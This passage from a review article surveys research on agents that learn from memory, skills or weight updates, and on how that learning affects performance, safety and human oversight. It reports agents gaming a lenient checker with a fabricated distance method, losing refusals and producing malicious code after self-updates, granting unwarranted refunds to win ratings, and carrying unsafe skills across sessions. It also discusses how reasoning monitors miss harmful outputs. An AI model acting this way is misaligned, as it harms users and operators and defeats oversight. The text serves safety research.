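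A bad method can also spread after a success. In one task, the agent had to say whether a university was less than an hour's drive from Pittsburgh's airport. The map site didn't return a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula and multiplied it by 1.3. It answered "yes", and the checker tested only for that answer. The writer saved the method as a "robust routing fallback", and the agent used it on later tasks. How often it did so depended on how early the note entered the memory, which helps explain why identical runs diverged.

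The researchers then gave the writer the scoring criteria, the browser's error messages and a warning against unsupported actions. This raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffle and by 1.1 points in the second, but both scores remained below the plain agent's 54.8%. A deployed agent could have the error messages and the warning, but not the scoring criteria.

A more flexible memory did no better. On a benchmark of office software, an agent that could rewrite its own instructions and skill files scored 22.3%, compared with 24.5% without a memory. With a second model, it scored 29.7%, compared with 30.5% without one. Synapse, which stores whole trajectories, had the best result, raising the success rate on SCUBA from 29.7% to 33.2%, or about nine more tasks.

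### The same tokens spent on more steps

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* compares a plain agent with agents that use one of three memory methods: Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank or Agent Skill Induction. Agent Skill Induction turns successful attempts into short Python functions that the agent can call later. The memory agents could take up to 10 steps per task, as in their released versions. The plain agent could take up to 15, and a simple program removed duplicate text from its pages to save tokens.

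The table shows average success rates over three runs on 655 WebArena tasks, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, up to 15 steps | 44.8% (74) | 32.7% (90) | 42.1% (96) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3% (99) | 27.0% (89) | 38.0% (115) |
| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0% (107) | 29.0% (100) | 40.2% (126) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (83) | 24.6% (81) | 37.0% (102) |

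No memory method beat the plain agent on average with any model. The budgets don't match exactly, and with GPT-5.4-mini the plain agent used about 11% more tokens than ReasoningBank. Agent Workflow Memory tied with the plain agent on the forum tasks with Gemini, and ReasoningBank tied with the plain agent on WorkArena-L1 at 55.6%.

The extra steps don't fully explain the result. According to the published scores for each site, a plain Gemini agent with only 10 steps and no text removal solved 41.4% of the tasks, using about 73,000 tokens per task. That matches the best memory method with two-thirds of the tokens. ReasoningBank ran on separate software with different prompts, so the comparison with it is less exact than the other two.

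Many of the stored workflows came from attempts that the judge had wrongly approved. On the shopping site, 49.5% of the workflows that Agent Workflow Memory created with Gemini and 52.3% of those it created with GPT-5.4-mini came from failed trajectories. On the forum, the shares were 11% and 19%, which may be why the method tied there. But wrong approvals can't be the only problem, because the memories in the fragility study had true verdicts and still didn't clearly help.

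A stored workflow can also be too simple for a new request. One user wanted the highest-rated ceiling light costing more than $1,000. The agent followed a workflow for buying a highest-rated product, which was to sort the list and take the top result, so it bought the wrong light. The agent without stored workflows checked both the rating and the price.

Agent Skill Induction tests each new function before storing it, but broken functions can pass. The agent calls the function and then continues with the task, and the function passes if the judge approves the whole attempt. On the shopping site with GPT-5.4-mini, 72% of the functions failed on their first call. In more than half of those cases, the agent finished the task with ordinary clicks and the broken function entered the library.

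### Seven games with hidden scores

In *S³Gym*, models practise under lenient rules and take the test under stricter ones. For example, a Minesweeper player has two extra lives in practice, but in the test the first mine ends the game. The other games are Tetris, Snake, Plants vs. Zombies, a chess variant in which the model must predict where the pieces will be, a puzzle about making numbers cancel out, and a repeated game in which players cooperate or cheat. Each model played 30 practice games of each kind, with three test games after every third one. The model scored its own moves and never saw the true scores.

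The researchers compared putting the raw history of the model's practice games in its context with putting in a summary of tips that the model had written from those games. Neither was better overall. Across seven models and seven games, summaries led to more improvement in 25 cases and raw history in 21, with three ties. With GPT-5.5, summaries raised the average chess score from 0.02 to 0.53 but lowered the Plants vs. Zombies score from 44.0 to 33.5. The Plants vs. Zombies tips, such as building defences early, were reasonable but left out details that raw history preserves, like which lane was under threat at a given moment.

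These comparisons count only the times when a score was above its starting level, so a score that merely fluctuates looks like some improvement. The scores fluctuate a lot because each test uses only three games.

The models often misjudged their moves. In chess, their judgments of whether a move had earned anything matched the true score only 49.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Agreement was 66.5% in the cooperation game and between 82% and 88% in the others, though many moves there earn nothing and are easy to judge. More accurate judging was not associated with more improvement at the next test.

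The third way of using experience was to train the model's weights. Qwen3-8B trained for 19 rounds on its practice games, keeping moves it had scored highly and dropping or correcting the rest. In Plants vs. Zombies, its test score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed at exactly 6, so the model had probably settled into one poor way of playing. In the cooperation game, its score rose from 0 to an average of 8.7, with a peak of 30. It made small or temporary gains in chess and Snake, and always scored zero in the other three games.

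### Where memory does help

Memory helps most when a later task depends on a fact that the agent can't find again. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 26 short series of tasks for a personal assistant. An early task might contain a preference, a procedure or a correction that a later task requires but doesn't repeat. The researchers clear the agent's context between tasks and run each later task twice with the same prompt and tools, once with access to what the agent stored and once without.

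In an agent framework called Hermes, all seven models did better with memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4, which rose from 0.51 to 0.75. Remembering facts added 0.23 to 0.37, while reusing procedures added only 0.03 to 0.19. Another framework, Agent-Zero, scored 0.08 lower with memory than without it when running MiniMax-M2.7.

The gap between an agent's scores with and without memory can grow even when both scores fall. When Xue and colleagues made Hermes check its memory before answering, the gap grew from 0.13 to 0.17, but the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The gap grew only because the score without memory fell further. Developers should therefore look at the score with memory as well as the gap.

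Outside feedback also matters. In *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and finance, and received an evaluator's feedback after every task. Working through the tasks in sequence, with a growing library of written skills, beat starting fresh each time in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field. The average score rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers ordered the tasks from easy to hard to encourage transfer, so the gain might be smaller with a shuffled order.

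The skill library itself seems to have added little, since the agent did about as well when it just kept its past tasks and feedback in its context. Across two models and three fields, the average score was 0.469 when the agent started fresh, 0.582 with the library, and 0.585 with plain context. The library was slightly better for short exact answers, and plain context was usually better for open-ended ones. Some of the gain may come from learning how the evaluator wants answers written. On short medical questions, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% after a few dozen tasks, which is probably too large a gain to come from medical knowledge alone.

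### Newer models and the replies

The little evidence from the strongest models of late 2026 is discouraging. *REM* (2026) tests a memory for coding agents on five models. The three weaker models gained one to four percentage points, but the two that solved more than 47% of the tasks without the memory lost between two and nine points when they used it. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. *REM* suggests that the notes distracted an agent that would have found the fault by itself. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have had about 100 tasks, and each model had only one run in this comparison, so any single result could be due to chance.

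*MemoryTax* (2026) reports a similar pattern for recalling old conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory product Mem0 scored 78%, against 74% when the model read the whole conversation. With GPT-6 Luna, Mem0 scored 80% and reading the whole conversation scored 92%. With Claude Opus 5.5, both methods scored 95%, but building the memory cost $25.88, more than the $17.84 for the entire run without it. The test measures recall rather than learning from tasks, and an agent with years of records couldn't fit them all in its context. *EvoLink-Bench* includes GPT-6.1 Terra, but its runs had unequal budgets and too few repeats to measure the noise.

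No study here meets all the requirements for a fair test.

| Study | Runs | Order varied | Equal token budget | Separate test tasks | Memory switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 3 to 6 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* | 3 | No | Roughly | No | Yes |
| *S³Gym* | 1 | No | Equal steps only | Yes | Starting score only |
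| Xue and colleagues | 3 | No | No | Later tasks in each series | Yes |
| Guan and colleagues | Single scores | No | No | No | Yes |

The negative results for written memory in *S³Gym* and *REM* are weaker evidence because the tests were small. The two retests on WebArena were larger, with hundreds of tasks and at least three runs. They don't rule out a gain of a point or two from ReasoningBank in the default order, which a company with thousands of tasks a day might want.

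A stronger objection is that both retests relied mainly on small, cheap models, which may write poor notes. In line with this, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell the most with ReasoningBank, by eight points. A stronger model could write better notes, but it also has less to learn. Yan and colleagues found only small and mixed changes when they tested ReasoningBank with three stronger models.

The best counterargument is that WebArena is a poor test of memory's benefits. The budget comparison acknowledges that its tasks are mostly self-contained, so an agent seldom needs anything from an earlier one. ACE helped a strong model on AppWorld, where error messages expose many mistakes. In PAST-Bench, the earlier tasks or stored records supplied the missing fact, and in ContinualSkillBench, an evaluator supplied the feedback. If a user tells an agent that a site puts the month first, the agent will probably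 benefit from remembering it. But these experiments don't show that the agent could have discovered the date format from a page that only displays "thank you".

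## Effects on safety and human oversight

Before release, developers test whether an agent refuses harmful requests and avoids causing damage while it works. The result holds only for the version they tested. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, state the problem as an inequality. Let J(A) be the probability that agent A keeps to the safety rule that applies to a task. After K updates, it is possible that

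J(A_K) < J(A_0),

even if the updates made the agent better at its job and nobody tried to corrupt it.

A developer can test the exact agent that users will get if its memory is fixed offline and is in place during the safety tests. If the memory keeps growing online, each customer has a different, untested agent after a few weeks. Weight updates create the same problem, and they also affect tasks for which the agent would never have retrieved a note from memory.

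### Harmless experience and harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. They used Agent Workflow Memory as the fixed offline memory and ReasoningBank as the growing online memory. The table shows how many of 100 harmful browser tasks the agents carried out. The agents in the last column had no memory, but their instructions contained as much extra text as the memory would have added.

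| Model | No memory | Offline memory | Online memory | Longer instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 53 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 77 | 79 | 68 |

With the offline memory, the rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks, which is unlikely to be chance. Longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the notes must be responsible. The comparison between the two memories is rough because they learned from different numbers of tasks (812 offline, 106 online), but a fixed memory doesn't seem safer in itself. Its advantage is that the developer can measure the damage before release.

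Zhao and colleagues conclude that notes that look harmless can still encourage an agent to act, without teaching it when to refuse. In a household simulator, one harmful request was to pour water on an alarm clock and switch it on. The notes in the agent's context advised it to focus on the objects a task needs and to find an object before using it.

Part of the effect comes from the agent becoming more competent, though. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, the notes mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Without the notes, the agent may have been safe only because its plans were unusable.

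In the online household runs, the researchers repeated the safety tests every 20 tasks. Most of the rise came early, and no model's rate returned to its starting level. In a separate web run of more than 800 tasks, the rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%, a small change for a test with 657 cases. When the stream also contained harmful tasks, storing the agent's refusals kept the rate down, but the agent succeeded at fewer ordinary tasks.

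### Changes to memory, workflows, tools and weights

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for the same kind of drift in four parts of an agent. To test memory, they had a coding agent distill strategies from three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that yielded harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced harmful code. Adding a one-line warning to treat memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

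A program spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps the agent used to solve coding problems. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and harmful results rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final workflow made three independent attempts and chose among them. This looked harmless, but the choosing step preferred more complete answers, and more complete malicious code does more damage.

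In a test of tool reuse, eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it on a similar task where the input might be dangerous, such as a malicious archive file. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In nearly half of these cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. The study did not test agents on the second task without a stored tool, so some of these failures may come from ordinary careless programming rather than tool reuse.

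Updating a model's weights reduced safety more gradually. One model wrote its own coding problems and trained on its solutions, and its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell slowly over 200 training steps. A program checked the answers, so unreliable grading can't easily explain the decline. A computer-use agent that trained on its own attempts stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Extra safety training helped only a little, raising one model's safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

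### Learning to please instead of doing the job

A memory can also change an agent's behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations and tested it with ten queries after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. The memory stored this as a success, and the agent began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. The customer's rating served as the substitute for a true reward, and it didn't reflect the company's loss from refunds.

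The researchers also wrote 40 short histories of actions and ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each followed by a new query. In 71.8% of cases on average, models chose the action that had earned high ratings over the one that served the user or the company. In one medical case, a user had been shot and the agent told them to breathe deeply.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats this test on 11 newer models. Averaged over its published results, unsafe responses rose from 12.5% without the histories to 66.4% with them. In customer service, GPT-5.2's unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can still drift in other settings. The notes in the browser experiment made it less safe, and it reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases.

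The rerun also contradicts Shao and colleagues' finding that models gave no unsafe responses without a memory. The newer models averaged 48% unsafe responses in sales before they had any history, so the sales cases exaggerate the effect of memory. Both studies used only histories written to make the wrong action attractive, so neither can show how often memory leads to unsafe responses in real use.

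*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of biased users more directly. Nine models answered questions on subjects such as health and finance, with misleading notes planted in their memory. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. Over three rounds, the share of unsafe answers rose from 76% to 86% with this feedback and fell from 76% to 75% without it.

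A second set of tasks, in which the agents used tools, gives weaker evidence. Unsafe actions also increased over the rounds, but two of the models were also run without a memory, and their unsafe actions increased by a similar amount in those runs, about 11 points. The increase may have come from riskier later tasks rather than from the memory.

In *SEABench*, a personal assistant could change its instructions, memory or tools after feedback on whether it had completed a task. In one update, it made a tool's removal of private details optional instead of the default. On later tasks, the assistant broke a safety rule in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for a copy that couldn't learn.

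The benchmark's main result shows a larger difference, with the learning agent failing in 316 of 720 tests and the copy in none. However, Das and colleagues used an automated search to find cases where only the learning agent failed, so the copy has no failures because of how the tests were selected. The search also influenced the larger set of attempts, so the eight-point difference there is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use.

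### Hostile content in a stored memory

A malicious instruction normally stops influencing an agent without memory when the session ends, but an agent with memory can save the instruction's advice in a note that remains. The note may no longer show where the advice came from, and a later request on a similar subject can bring it back into the context as if it were the agent's own experience.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) tested whether unsafe skills saved in one session lead to harm in a later one, using 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods. Each agent worked through nine malicious and nine harmless tasks, saving skills as it went. The researchers then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agent three ordinary requests in a new session. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there.

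Harm in the new session averaged 13.1%, but only 1.5% when the agents had learned from harmless tasks alone. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience makes agents less safe, probably because the two studies measured different things. Notes from harmless tasks make an agent more willing to carry out a harmful request, but they seldom make it do harm when the request is innocent.

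Mao and colleagues also compared several defences on one agent with two skill-writing methods. Their own defence, SafeEvolve, uses a language model to check each new skill for unsafe steps and removes any it finds. When the agent retrieves skills, SafeEvolve ranks them by usefulness and risk. It also retires skills linked to harm. A gentler version first checks that a repaired skill still works, and can quarantine a suspect skill instead of deleting it.

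| Defence | Harm on ordinary requests | Ordinary requests completed | Unsafe skill retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% | 35.3% |
| SecureClaw (existing security rules) | 4.7% | 60.0% | 24.7% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| SafeEvolve, gentler version | 5.3% | 52.0% | 11.3% |

With 150 test requests per row, the three defences differ by only one or two harmful results. The existing security rules also let the agent complete more of its work. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that unsafe skills reached the agent much less often, which could matter if a later task triggered one.

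Safety instructions alone gave less protection against the misleading notes in *MemEvoBench* than a tool for correcting the agent's memory combined with web search. In the third round with biased feedback, the instructions lowered unsafe answers from 86% to 70%, while the tool and web search lowered them to 50%. Some of that reduction probably came from looking up the facts.

The effect of a warning also depends on the model. When agents considered using outside code with hidden malicious parts, a reminder to check the code cut the rate of unsafe adoption from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88% to 83% for the Doubao model.

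### What people can inspect and undo

The strongest argument for written memory is that people can read and edit it, which they can't do with weights. A developer can restore the original model, with its 99.4% refusal rate, by deleting the coding agent's strategies.

However, reading the notes may not be enough to find the dangerous ones. Each of the household notes was harmless on its own. In the skill study, a model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and the steps from one widely tested method scored about 4 out of 5.

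A note's effect can also depend on the situation. In Nakayashiki's study of lessons from chance failures, the lessons that misled models after a reported failure led them to choose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time after a reported success. A reviewer who tested such a lesson only after a successful run would probably approve it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking safety at each update and again when the agent reuses what it stored.

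| Oversight measure | Where it applies | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the memory before release | Offline | Safety tests with the memory loaded do reveal drift. None of these studies measured whether human reviewers find the harmful notes. |
| Log of changes, with rollback | Online memory and weights | Shao and colleagues propose it without testing it. Mao and colleagues tested automatic quarantine and retirement of skills. |
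| Periodic re-evaluation | Online memory and weights | Two studies used it to detect drift. Neither tested a rule for stopping or reverting the agent. |
| Human approval of lessons | Mainly online memory | Anthropic's "dreaming" offers it, but there is no published measurement of its effect on safety. |
| Monitoring of the agent's reasoning | All settings | Das and colleagues tested it on one model. |

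The reasoning monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools, because the reasoning can look normal when the fault is inside the tool. False alarms would also be a burden in practice: if 20 of every 1,000 outputs were harmful, the monitor would stop about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 95 safe ones. It also needs access to the model's full reasoning, which some providers hide.

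Periodic re-evaluation has to be frequent and large enough to be useful. The refund agent changed within ten conversations, so a monthly test could come too late. If an agent responds unsafely to 10% of queries, a test with ten queries has a 35% chance of missing the problem (0.9¹⁰), while one with 100 will almost certainly reveal it. Such testing is expensive enough that Zhao and colleagues limited their online web experiment to 106 learning tasks because of the cost of repeating the safety tests.

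Rollback also needs a trigger. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undid a system's changes to itself unless they led to faster long-term gains in reward. A deployed agent has no such reward for its users' tasks. A fixed set of safety tests can partly replace it, because developers decide in advance which requests the agent should refuse. They could save the agent's memory or weights at each test and restore the last version that passed.
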